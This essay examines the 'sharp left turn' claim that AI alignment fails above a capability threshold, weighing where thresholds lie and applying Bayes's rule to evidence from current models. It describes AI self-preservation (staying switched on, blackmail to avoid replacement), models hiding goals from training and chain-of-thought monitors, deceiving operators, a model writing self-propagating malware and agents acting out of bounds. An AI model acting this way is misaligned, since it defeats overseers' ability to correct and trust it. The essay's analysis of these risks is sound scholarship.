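# "Not yet capable enough to fail": capability thresholds, testability and evidence from current language models

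## The claim that alignment fails above a capability threshold

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Developers have had a good deal of success at this with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which mostly do what users ask and refuse what their developers forbid. Some researchers think alignment will nevertheless fail once a system's capabilities pass a critical threshold, and that today's models behave well because they have not reached it. Critics object that any amount of good behavior by models would be consistent with a theory of this kind.

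A large language model learns from a huge quantity of text and then produces text. With access to tools such as a web browser or a command line, it can also act as an agent and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines capabilities in its glossary as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them, and alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A model can therefore be very capable and badly aligned, or the reverse. Developers work on both in training. They first train the model to predict the next word in text, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then adjust it using examples of good answers, people's ratings of its own answers, and rewards for solving hard problems.

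No training covers every situation a model will meet, and generalization is how the model behaves in situations its training didn't cover. A model generalizes a capability if it learns arithmetic from worked examples and then correctly adds two numbers it has never seen. It generalizes its alignment if it learns in ordinary chats not to assist with fraud and still declines when a user gives it control of a bank account. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment. He worries that smarter machines will end up in settings less and less like their training, where the values they learnt may not carry over.

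How alignment generalizes is hard to predict even in small models. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four openly available models on one value at a time, drawn from Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, and measured how each model's adherence to dozens of other values changed. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values predicted almost none of the spillover (a rank correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied the two values was a better predictor, at 0.45, but still left most of the pattern unexplained. The experiment did not test for a capability threshold, but a developer who cannot tell from a value's description what else training on it will change has little basis for forecasting the behavior of a far more capable system.

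### The sharp left turn

The best-known version of the threshold claim comes from *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022), published in June 2022. Nate Soares predicted that some team will eventually build an AI whose abilities reach far beyond its training, so that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less by itself. He predicted that its alignment will, at the same time, turn out to have been shallow. Soares, who now heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its pessimism about AI, named this event the sharp left turn. He has in mind intelligence general enough to be dangerous, the sort that humans have and chimpanzees lack, and the AI need not rewrite its own code.

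Soares argues that abilities generalise further than alignment because good capabilities form something like an "attractor well", a hollow into which a ball rolls from many different starting points. A system can learn the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully from all sorts of training tasks, and those lessons rest on a simple logical structure, much as countless facts about counting apples rest on arithmetic. A system under pressure to perform therefore tends to move towards general competence wherever it began. But the goal that this competence serves is a free parameter. A system can reason superbly in pursuit of almost anything, and Soares sees no well of comparable strength that draws goals towards the intended ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, his colleague at MIRI, had made a similar point about feedback, in a passage that Steven Byrnes (2025) quotes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*.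 Yudkowsky's point was that reality "hits back" at a wrong belief, because predictions fail, but not at a goal that fits every training case and departs from the designers' wishes elsewhere.

On this account, greater competence also weakens the constraints developers put in. A system with almost any aim will achieve more of it by staying switched on, so the system's own reasoning works against a trained habit of accepting shutdown. In a follow-up, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares added that he expects much of the new ability to come from outside the training process, just as most of what modern humans can do comes from culture and textbooks and little from their genes. Corrections that work through training would then miss the part of the system that is changing. He responded to the observation that capabilities and alignment seem fairly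 tightly coupled in present systems by saying he does not expect them to stay coupled after the turn. The turn would end in disaster only if people also failed to notice it or to repair the damage in time.

Soares supports this structural argument with an analogy to human evolution, but critics deny the argument's central premise. In *Alignment will happen by default*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2025) argues that there is an attractor for goals too: models learn what people count as good and bad from the text they are first trained on, and a little further training pushes them into the good region. Byrnes attributes part of the disagreement to the two sides picturing different kinds of AI. If people supervise each step of a system's learning, its alignment has a fair chance of keeping up with its capabilities. Soares is describing a harder case, in which a system keeps learning by itself and discovers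 options nobody trained it for.

### The OpenMind story

Soares illustrates the hypothesis with a fictional team called OpenMind, which trains AI systems in many video games and simulated environments. The team finds it easy to point the systems at objectives that the operators describe in English. It trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for limiting side effects. It also drills them on moral dilemmas, including whether to poison an operator's opponent, and the systems learn the right answers as readily as they learn anything else. OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy after all.

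Then one system takes the turn. One lesson that survives is OpenMind's training against convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely. This holds up in new domains because it is a lesson about accuracy, which the capabilities well reinforces. The system's willingness to be shut down has no such support and does not last. The system develops the goal of staying on, and of deceiving its operators if that is useful.

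In the story, the test results were correct for the systems that OpenMind had at the time. Those systems really did accept removal from the games and didn't cheat on the tests, and nobody misread the results. OpenMind's mistake was to assume that the results would hold for a system with far more options and a much better understanding of its own situation.

### What critics point to

Real developers now have results much like OpenMind's. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) point out in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that millions of people use language models every day in situations that their training never contained, and often give them new tools. These critics think the pessimists' theory most naturally predicts that users would catch models plotting to kill everyone, yet this rarely if ever happens. Models have also become far more controllable from one generation to the next, and the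 critics attribute this to ordinary engineering, as OpenAI released models, saw problems and patched them.

Developers' own measurements support part of this. Jan Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, describes a test in which one AI agent tries to lure a model into misbehaviour, for instance by casting it as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and a second model judges the result. Anthropic's models improved markedly on this test between May and November 2025. Agentic misalignment, Anthropic's term for behaviour such as blackmailing people to avoid replacement, fell to almost nothing after fairly simple changes to training. Pachocki likewise reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

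Language models' sound answers to moral questions are an older piece of evidence. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) recalled that MIRI's researchers had often described identifying human values as a hard problem, and argued that GPT-4 was already pretty good at it. Soares had discounted such evidence in 2022, writing that a model's ability to learn to answer moral questions as well as other questions was "not much evidence either way", since knowing the right answer differs from acting on it.

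A case from 2025 gives that distinction some support. Chatbots asked in the abstract how to treat a user with symptoms of psychosis recommend sensible things, such as telling the person to get some sleep. In long conversations with such users, some of the same chatbots fed the delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize this in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also discuss other edge cases, including an early version of Claude Opus 4 that left itself secret notes and tried to write self-propagating malware. Barnett and colleagues reply that such episodes are rare, and that they resemble human vices and so count against the idea of alien drives. They may be right about the drives, but a model can still say what is right and then do something else. Models' answers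 to moral questions are therefore the weakest evidence in the critics' case.

Their point about new tools also needs a qualification. Most alignment methods and tests deal with conversational models. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard training from human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not in agentic tasks. Pachocki describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents obeyed a ban on manipulating people but took other actions that were plainly out of bounds. Models often behave well in unfamiliar settings, but they do so less consistently when acting as agents than in conversation.

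### The deferral reply

Suppose that the critics are broadly right about current models. Soares can grant it. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview, the host Spencer Greenberg asked him why the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-5 should not give people hope. Soares answered that two theories predict that progress. On one, developers are learning to make AIs care about the right things. On the other, AIs care about strange things that happen to overlap with the right ones during training. What people see now is therefore "not evidence either way". This is the deferral reply, so called because it puts off the test of the hypothesis to systems that do not yet exist. It runs as follows:

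1. The hypothesis predicts that alignment fails in systems above a critical threshold, T, and that systems below T will mostly behave well.
2. Current language models are below T.
3. So the good behaviour of current models is what the hypothesis predicts, and does not count against it.

The second half of step 1 matters because a hypothesis about only systems above T would predict nothing about current models, and their good behaviour would be merely compatible with it. In 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Soares made the stronger prediction that AIs would get better at various alignment metrics ahead of the turn and so create a false sense of security. Step 2 is more open to challenge because it needs a way to locate T without waiting for a failure. Otherwise, any model that behaves well will count as below T just because it behaves well.

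Some people who are much more hopeful than Soares share part of his reasoning. Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, calls the present task alignment "on easy mode" because models are not yet superhuman and people can still read and understand what they produce. Once that is no longer true, he expects many current methods not to work the same way. His colleague Evan Hubinger (2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned, but titled his essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Neither position amounts to the deferral reply. Leike says that today's evidence will stop applying at some point, and he thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable. Soares also predicts what will happen after that point, and this prediction needs separate support, which steps 1 to 3 do not provide.

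### Shallow or disguised

The argument also leaves open why a model below the threshold behaves well. One explanation is that the behaviour is sincere but shallow. On this explanation, the model has picked up what Soares, in the Clearer Thinking interview, calls "shallow, superficial drives for proxies of the training targets", and nothing in it works against its makers. For example, a chatbot that learns from users' approval may come to seek approval. In most conversations, seeking approval and being helpful lead to the same reply, but with a deluded user they lead to different ones. A more capable model has more options, so there are more occasions for the two to diverge.

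The other explanation is that the model has aims of its own and disguises them, cooperating while it is weak because cooperation serves those aims. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the moment when such an AI stops pretending the treacherous turn. The OpenMind story starts with the first explanation and ends with this one. The systems' good behaviour is shallow throughout the tests, and they develop the wish to deceive only at the turn.

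Critics tend to argue against the disguise explanation. Barnett and colleagues compare the suspicion that models are only pretending to be nice with the suspicion that a coworker's homemade cookies are poisoned, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence. Garriga-Alonso argued in November 2025 that models too weak to take over are also too weak to hide their scheming in the chain of thought, the written reasoning that many of them produce before they answer, and that nobody has seen a plan for world takeover there. Both are reasonable replies to someone who believes that present models are plotting, though the second has since lost some force because Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on reading the chain of thought less and less. Neither reply does much to challenge the shallow explanation, since a model with shallow drives has no plot to find. Evidence that good behaviour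 persists as a model's abilities and options grow would count against that explanation, but it is disputed whether any model's abilities and options have yet grown enough to provide such evidence.

Three questions remain about the threshold hypothesis. The first is whether it makes any difference to what anyone should expect to observe before a catastrophe. Soares himself grants that most of the advance evidence he expects has already appeared. The second is whether a claim so hard to test can deserve the high credence that he and Yudkowsky give it. The third is whether the deferral reply follows from the original theory or is an ad hoc defence that the theory's proponents can repeat each time a more capable model behaves well.

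## Where the threshold is said to lie, and whether it has moved

Nobody can check the claim that current models are below the critical threshold without knowing where the threshold is. Between 2022 and 2025, writers who share some or all of Soares's pessimism proposed at least five different locations. These differences matter more now because the models of late 2026 are extremely good at some of the things the proposals mention and poor at others.

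### What models could do by late 2026

The most impressive results are in mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* (Understanding AI) quotes Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, who called the disproof a milestone, and Daniel Litt, who called it the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself. By August OpenAI had ten more results, on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) notes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that these results cost less than $2,000 each.

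Models have done less well at practical work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) surveys the year's evidence about when to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a human breadth of ability, and reports that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks. The best attempts to measure this weakness are odd experiments: simulated vending machines, an "AI Village" that organises live events, and a real cafe and shop whose AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork by themselves. 80,000 Hours considers the nature of this gap between performance on clean and messy tasks one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

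### The generality that chimpanzees lack

In 2022, Soares placed the threshold at the general intelligence that chimpanzees lack. He expects capabilities to jump there because they did with humans. He argues that once people had machines, they sharply outperformed every other animal on airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity, though evolution had not first bred them for rocketry. An AI would show this generality by working very well in domains far from its training, including domains that let it reshape the world.

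The proofs of 2026 only partly fit that description. They go well past what people knew, but in a subject that developers train models on heavily. A model that picked up bioengineering the way humans picked up rocketry would fit better. On a literal reading, though, models crossed this line some time ago, since no chimpanzee can follow a proof. *AGI is Here*, a post from 2026, argues that models already amount to a minimum viable version of AGI, and suggests that the announcement should perhaps have come earlier, with Claude Opus 4 or GPT-5. The comparison with chimpanzees is not much use as a marker if people who believe that models have crossed the line can't say when they did.

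It also conflates generality with the ability to threaten the world alone. Every healthy adult has the generality that chimpanzees lack, but hardly any adult has that ability. Soares was predicting an AI with both, and the uneven record of 2026 makes it easier to imagine an AI with only one.

He did list what might change his mind, but the list gives other people no test to apply. A technical understanding of intelligence might persuade him, and so might systems that pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he called these thresholds "ephemeral" and hoped to know them when he saw them. Full superintelligence without a turn would certainly convince him, though too late to be useful.

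### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book places the threshold at the point where an AI would succeed if it tried to kill everyone. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, "before" is the period when an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals, and "after" begins at the threshold. Engineers can test their ideas only before the threshold, but the ideas have to work after it, on the first try.

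The meaning of this threshold is clear enough, but where it lies depends on the rest of the world as well as on the AI. Better computer security would raise it, and handing more factories and power stations to AI would lower it, even if the model stayed the same. Observers also couldn't see an AI cross it, because an AI that could win but never tries looks just like one that couldn't. They have to look instead for abilities that would help an AI win, and the book mentions escaping onto the internet, self-improvement and inventing new kinds of biotechnology. AI has made some progress in breaking into other people's systems. 80,000 Hours mentions that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but that is a long way from defeating humanity. Models that struggle with complex real-world tasks don't look able to out-invent the world's biologists, so late 2026 very probably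 still falls "before" the threshold.

Barnett and colleagues deny that there is a sharp gap to cross. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to switch off but can't take over the world. They argue that AIs will likewise spend a long time able to resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and that people will use that time to find and correct problems. They also compare AI development to engineering humans for greater intelligence. After many generations, the enhanced humans could easily defeat everyone else, but society would get more than one try at making the process safe because many intermediate generations would come first.

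The book's online supplement answers a similar objection with a story about dragons. In it, people who try to enslave unfriendly dragons gain little if the dragons grow up slowly, because the adults will "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would help.

They are right that the story is no evidence. But a gradual approach can still end in an irreversible step. If a bank raises a customer's credit limit slightly every month, there will still be a first month in which a default would ruin the bank. The example of enhanced humans includes such a step too, because once the enhanced can defeat everyone else, everyone else's safety depends on what the enhanced want. Both sides can therefore accept that there is an "after", but they disagree about how much people can learn before it. People will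 learn a lot if a moderately powerful AI with bad aims tends to act on them too early and lose, but much less if it waits, or if the bad aims appear only once greater power gives it more options.

The continuum does somewhat weaken the deferral reply, though. If capability rises smoothly towards the threshold, a model most of the way there should be more informative than one at the bottom, so a defender can't treat both as equally irrelevant.

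### The ability to hide goals

An earlier proposal puts an important line before the power to win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024), wrote a dialogue, mostly about a Ponzi scheme, in which one character sketches five stages of AI development and admits to oversimplifying:

1. The model complies, and isn't smart enough to consider wiping anyone out. There is probably nothing much beneath the surface to contradict its behaviour.
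2. The model can think about wiping out humanity and talks about foolish plans for it, with no deep drive behind them. The example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Companies train the talk away, and from then on nobody can trust what models say about themselves.
3. The model has more coherent goals, but training can still suppress the ones it blurts out, much as adults can with a seven-year-old.
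4. The model is smart enough to keep quiet. Training can't remove a goal that the model neither mentions nor acts on where the training process would register it.
5. The model calculates that it would win, and acts.

Stage five corresponds to the "after" of the 2025 book. At stage four, good behaviour is no longer much evidence about a model's goals, because the model shows people what they want to see. Its ordinary conduct therefore can't reveal that it has reached this stage, but its abilities might. Testers can instruct a model to pursue a secret aim and see whether monitors catch it. This measures how well the model can conceal an aim, but doesn't settle whether it has anything of its own to conceal.

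It is hard to say where current models stand on this scale. Blackmail has nearly disappeared from Anthropic's tests. A believer in the stages can read this as a company suppressing the outbursts of a stage-three model, while an optimist can read it as training that worked. It would also fit a model that has just reached stage four. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less on reading its models' chains of thought, which makes the later stages a little more plausible because a model could more easily form a plan without anyone reading it.

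The deferral reply works only for models below stage four. Someone who thinks models have passed that stage can't explain the models' good behaviour by saying they aren't capable enough yet. That person has to argue that the models are already deceiving people, which needs evidence from the present.

### Open-ended learning

Byrnes's proposal is the easiest to test. He argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that intellectual progress needs three things, which are generating ideas, selecting good ones, and open-ended accumulation, in which new ideas build on those already selected. Human communities have all three. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even with no new data. An AI that could do this in every field would keep discovering options that nobody had prepared it for, and Byrnes thinks its alignment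 would come under strain at that point.

Selection is the difficult part. A chess program can learn from an endless supply of games because a simple rule detects checkmate. Similarly, in mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean. Moral philosophy, military strategy and running a business have no such check. In these fields people rely on what Byrnes calls discernment, a feel for whether ideas make sense and fit together, which also improves with practice. People used discernment to build modern mathematics from scratch before proof assistants existed.

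Byrnes therefore said in 2025 that progress on proofs checked by Lean would not meet his condition. As far as he knew, AI had not yet proved any long-standing conjecture by itself. AI has since proved some, but he can discount many of those proofs without moving his threshold, because he explained in advance why they would not meet it.

The contrast between AI's skill at mathematics and its trouble with messy practical work fits Byrnes's account, though a shortage of discernment need not be the only cause. An AI that manages a shop gets some outside judgement, because customers choose whether to buy. On Byrnes's view, this is not enough. He compares experiments to fuel and discernment to the engine and steering wheel, because somebody has to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean.

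Byrnes thought that the public models of early 2025 could barely accumulate knowledge. People can permanently drop a belief they find to be wrong, and later textbooks leave it out, but a model keeps what it works out only until the session ends, unless its developers retrain it. A direct test would be to have a team of AIs work alone for a month in a field where no machine can check the answers, then compare what the team knew before and after. Byrnes expected the change to happen over perhaps a couple of years rather than in a single training run. Models that are strong where a machine can check the answer and weak elsewhere may be partway through it.

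### A different kind of system

The boldest proposal places the threshold between two kinds of AI. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis (2023) argued that the worry about AI was always about systems like humans, which model the world, pursue goals in it and can scheme. Optimists had been arguing that language models contain no such schemer. Ruthenis agreed, and concluded that language models are not the systems people were worried about. On this view, studying them to learn about AGI would be like studying gorilla neurology to learn how to win a debate about moral philosophy against a human.

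He concluded that, with the training methods of the time, developers could make language models a thousand times larger without the models becoming agents or ending the world. But he thought that a single limit kept them both safe and mediocre. They would do nothing "really interesting", such as making stellar scientific discoveries that created whole new fields by themselves. Developers were trying to remove that limit, and he thought the models would stop being safe if they succeeded, perhaps through a design change so small that nobody noticed it.

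Most versions of the deferral reply include only the prediction that current models will behave well, which optimists expect too. Ruthenis's version adds a risky prediction about what such models would never achieve.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, raised two objections in the comments. First, he argued that an AI needn't be smarter than people to transform the world. Well-aligned AIs with exactly human abilities, running cheaply at a hundred times human speed, could far exceed all existing alignment research within a year. Second, he thought AI agents might make human researchers obsolete while being unable to do any serious planning within a single forward pass through the network, the computation that produces each fragment of text. They would then have to plan in written words. If the words hid no code, people could read the plans, and most accounts of secret scheming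 would not apply. Greenblatt gave this outcome a probability of about 15%. Pachocki's report about chains of thought has probably made it less likely, since it depends on people being able to read those chains.

Greenblatt also thought "nearly no data" went too far, because researchers can learn a good deal from careful experiments on current models. He would have accepted the narrower claim that the absence of catastrophic misalignment in ordinary chatbots isn't much evidence about more powerful systems, but considered it unoriginal. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not be the most accurate but mostly stood by it.

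Ruthenis returned to the subject in March 2025 with *A Bear Case*, which holds that no known way of improving AI would lead to AGI. He predicted that reinforcement learning, which rewards models for success, would not generalize much beyond domains where answers are easy to check. He also expected reports of AI making discoveries by itself to turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. He doubted that longer chains of thought would lead to AI solving mathematics, but added that if it did, this "might invalidate the rest of my predictions". In the comments he put his confidence in the overall picture at about 80%.

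Read literally, the 2023 prediction still holds after the mathematical results of 2026, because no AI has invented a whole field. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, reports that the disproof relied crucially on ideas that go back, at least in retrospect, to earlier mathematicians. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) published a commentary that credits the model with assuming that Erdős was wrong and then applying known approaches with great persistence. It adds that a graduate student who had done this would now be a celebrity. Very few human mathematicians have founded a field, so founding one can't be a requirement for general intelligence. The looser claim, that language models would do nothing really interesting, is now false.

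The charge of cherry-picking does not defend Ruthenis's claim. Willison points out that OpenAI did not reveal how many problems it had tried without success before announcing its ten results. That makes it unclear how often models succeed, but has no bearing on whether they can. Ruthenis was talking about autonomous discovery, and Litt described the unit distance result as autonomous. Even Schneier on Security's sceptical *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026) accepted that models were producing stunning results at the level of PhD researchers, though it ranked them far below experienced academic mathematicians.

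A defender might reply that the leading models of 2026 differ from the language models of 2023 because they reason at length before answering and have had a great deal of reinforcement training. Ruthenis allowed in the comments that models built around a chain of thought might escape both of his limits, though he expected the computing costs to be prohibitive. If current models have escaped those limits, his guarantee of safety no longer covers them, and their good behaviour is evidence about something closer to the systems he was worried about. If they haven't, the supposedly mediocre class includes some models that make first-rate discoveries, and it is doubtful that safety and mediocrity ever came from a single limit.

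His 2025 prediction about easily checked domains has done better. 80,000 Hours notes that reasoning training in 2025 made models much better at mathematics, logic and coding, but didn't enable them to book a flight or organise an event that worked. Models still struggle with complex real-world tasks, which suggests that a gap of this kind remained in 2026. A few famous proofs fall short of solving mathematics, but they are a large step towards it. Ruthenis said this was the one outcome that might overturn the rest of his forecast, so his 80% ought to have come down.

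### Telling a fixed threshold from a moving one

Raising a threshold is sometimes right. People once supposed that good chess required general intelligence, and they were right to drop the idea when a narrow program played it well. A commenter on *A Bear Case* used this history to defend Ruthenis after another commenter complained that the evidence Ruthenis asked for amounted to AGI itself. The defender argued that tests only an AGI can pass will be very close to AGI, with the drawback that nobody may see AGI coming until the last moment.

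A fair test of a threshold is whether someone could use it to place a model above or below the line, given a full record of what the model can do but no information about its alignment. Byrnes's condition would allow a rough answer, and so would the before-and-after line, with a wide margin of error. Soares's comparison with chimpanzees would not. If the person must first know how the model behaved, the threshold adds nothing to what they already know.

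It also matters when a proponent says that a result does not count. Before AI had proved anything famous, Byrnes explained why machine-checked proofs would not count. Soares said in 2022 that good answers to moral questions would not sway him. Someone who first claims after the unit distance result that mathematics was never a sign of general intelligence needs an independent reason, and should be able to say which achievement would count instead. Proponents should also be willing to say what they would conclude if a model crossed the threshold and kept behaving well. Ruthenis came close to this in 2025, when he named the result that could overturn his forecast.

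Yudkowsky and Soares cite blackmail and cheating by current models as behaviour that their theory of alien drives predicts. But if these models are too weak for their good conduct to count as evidence, there must be some special reason to count their bad conduct. There may be one, since a single failure can show that a training method is unreliable while a single success can't show that it is reliable, but that has to be argued.

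The proponents have mostly not moved thresholds that they had clearly defined. Soares's 2022 prediction was already about an AI that could threaten the world more or less by itself, which is very nearly what the 2025 book means by "after". The greater danger is that a defender uses all five proposed thresholds without choosing between them. A model that passes Soares's comparison with chimpanzees may still lack discernment, and one with discernment may still be unable to win a war, so some threshold will remain uncrossed until very late.

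Ruthenis's boundary is the easiest to shift without anyone noticing. In 2025 he wrote that the dangerous new approach might be completely novel or might be a slight tweak to the design of language models. Developers make such tweaks constantly, so unless he says beforehand which one would matter, people can wait until a model goes badly wrong and then decide that it had the crucial tweak and that all the well-behaved models lacked it.

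## How much good behaviour below the threshold should lower credence

A proponent who is unsure at what level of capability alignment will fail can spread their credence over several possible levels, then work out how much each well-behaved model should lower their overall credence in failure. The drop may be large or tiny, depending on what they expected before seeing the model, but it is zero only in special cases.

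### Bayes's rule

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. Bayes's rule gives the change in a credence when new evidence arrives, and it is simplest with odds. A credence of 0.6 in a hypothesis leaves 0.4 for its rival, so the odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The rule is then:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Suppose a chatbot of 2026 is 90% likely to behave well under both the threshold hypothesis and a rival hypothesis that alignment keeps pace with capability. The ratio is then 0.9/0.9, or 1, so observing good behaviour doesn't change the odds between the two hypotheses. When Soares calls current progress "not evidence either way", he is in effect claiming that this ratio is 1 or very close to it.

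If he is right, good behaviour doesn't support his theory either. He predicted it, but optimists expected it too, so it gives nobody a reason to prefer his theory to theirs.

Good behaviour does count against a cruder pessimism, early failure, on which AIs misbehave badly at every level of capability. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.4 in a threshold, 0.4 in lasting alignment and 0.2 in early failure. Suppose also that good behaviour is 90% likely given a threshold or lasting alignment, but only 10% likely given early failure. After seeing good behaviour, their credences should be about 0.49 in a threshold, 0.49 in lasting alignment and 0.03 in early failure. Credence in a threshold has risen, but the total for the two pessimistic views has fallen from 0.6 to 0.51.

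This matters for a debate that was already under way in 2023. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* recounts that many people were asking whether GPT-4's good behaviour should make MIRI's researchers think alignment was easier. A pessimist who had always expected good behaviour at GPT-4's level could keep the same odds between alignment failing past a threshold and alignment lasting. But a pessimist who had also feared early trouble should have become somewhat less pessimistic overall.

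### Ten levels of capability

Suppose capability comes in ten levels. Someone has a credence of 0.6 that alignment will fail when models reach one of them, and thinks each level is equally likely, so each gets 0.06. The remaining 0.4 is their credence that alignment won't fail at any level. Models then reach level five, and nobody sees a failure.

That rules out a threshold at levels one to five, which had a combined credence of 0.3. The remaining credence is 0.3 for a threshold somewhere from six to ten and 0.4 for no threshold. These must sum to 1, so the credence in a threshold becomes 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The odds form gives the same answer. The chance of getting through five levels without reaching a threshold was 50% if one exists and 100% if none does. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.5, and the odds of a threshold fall from 1.5 to 0.75.

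The chance of failure at the next level has meanwhile gone up, from 0.06 to 0.06/0.7, or about 0.086. Both trends continue if the good behaviour does:

| Levels passed without failure | Credence that a threshold exists | Chance of failure at the next level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.073 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.086 |
| 7 | 0.31 | 0.103 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.130 |

Someone who had put the whole 0.6 above level five would still be at 0.6 after five levels without a failure, so the deferral reply is correct for them at that point. It doesn't stay correct forever. If they had spread the 0.6 evenly over levels six to ten, they would be down to 0.23 after nine levels without a failure.

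Most people will be somewhere in between, and how far their credence in a threshold should fall depends on how much of it was on capability levels that models have since passed. If a tenth of it was on those levels, a credence of 0.6 falls only to 0.57. Nobody has divided capability into ten levels, but the same reasoning applies to the rival proposals about where the threshold lies. Someone who took seriously the possibility that alignment might fail at the level literally described by the chimpanzee comparison should have lowered their credence noticeably, while someone who had always meant the power to defeat humanity has much less to revise.

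The starting credence also matters. A pessimist who begins at 0.95, spread evenly, will still be at 0.90 after five good levels. The odds have halved, as they did for the person who began at 0.6, but the credence has barely moved. Critics can't infer from this small change that the pessimist has ignored the evidence, and would do better to ask how the pessimist arrived at 0.95.

Some researchers do treat good behaviour as reassuring. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* argues that the first models plausibly capable of scheming gave reasons for comfort that, as far as its author knew, nobody had publicly forecast from theory alone. The post also lists evidence on the other side. Someone who had put some credence on trouble appearing at about this level of capability would reason this way.

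### Fruitless searches

The ten-level example has the same structure as the search for a lost letter in Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*. The letter is in an eight-drawer desk with probability 80%, and is equally likely to be in any of the drawers. After seven empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk has dropped to 1/3, while the chance of finding it in the next drawer has risen from 1/10 to 1/3.

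The general formulas are short. Let L be the starting credence that the thing is somewhere in the search area, n the number of equally likely places, and i the number of places already searched. Then:

credence that it is there at all = L(n − i)/(n − iL)

chance of finding it in the next place = L/(n − iL)

With L = 0.6, n = 10 and i = 5, these give the 0.43 and 0.086 of the ten-level example.

People are bad at estimating these chances. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students desk problems and equivalent ones about waiting for a late bus. Nobody produced a fully correct set of numbers, and only 12 had the overall chance falling while the chance for the next place rose. In about a third of the answers, students kept the overall chance fixed. One insisted, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" In nearly another third, they kept the chance per drawer fixed and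 took ten percentage points off the total for each empty drawer.

Both mistakes are easy to make about AI. Suppose someone spreads a credence of 0.6 evenly over ten capability levels, and behaviour is good at the first five. A pessimist who stays at 0.6 makes the same mistake as the student who answered 80%. An optimist who subtracts 0.06 for each good level arrives at 0.3, but the correct credence is 0.43.

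A developer can have good reason to feel better about alignment in general and still need to take more care with the next model than with the previous one. Optimists are also prone to miss this and conclude that the next model must be safer than the last. A party from a Graham Greene novel, which Falk and colleagues discuss, shows how the two risks can move in opposite directions. Six guests each pull a cracker, one of which may contain a bomb. If the chance of a bomb is initially one half, the first guest's risk is 1/12. After five harmless crackers, the chance that there was ever a bomb has fallen to 1/7, but the last guest's risk has risen to 1/7.

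That rise depends on each step covering new ground. A drunk man who forgets which keys he has tried may try the same key again, so his hope that any of them will work and his hope for the next attempt both decline. Another chatbot no more capable than the last is a bit like a key that has already failed, so its good behaviour is little evidence about higher thresholds, however many users it has.

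If L is 1, it stays at 1 however long the search goes on. In a story that Falk and colleagues cite, Sherlock Holmes is certain that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. As the busts are smashed one by one, his confidence in the theory never drops, and he becomes surer that the pearl is in the next one. Likewise, someone who is certain that alignment fails at one of the ten levels will respond to each level that passes without a failure by concluding that the failure must be close.

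Ruthenis came close to this in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* when he took the lack of hidden schemers in language models to show only that they are not AGI. In the ten-level example, good behaviour at five levels frees up 0.3 of credence. Bayes's rule divides this among the remaining possibilities in proportion to their credence, so 3/7 goes to higher thresholds and 4/7 to there being no threshold. Moving all of it to higher thresholds would keep the total credence in a threshold at 0.6, which the evidence does not justify. Ruthenis can answer that he never expected language models to be AGI, and called this the default view, so he had little credence at their level to free up. This is a good answer if he held that view before the evidence came in.

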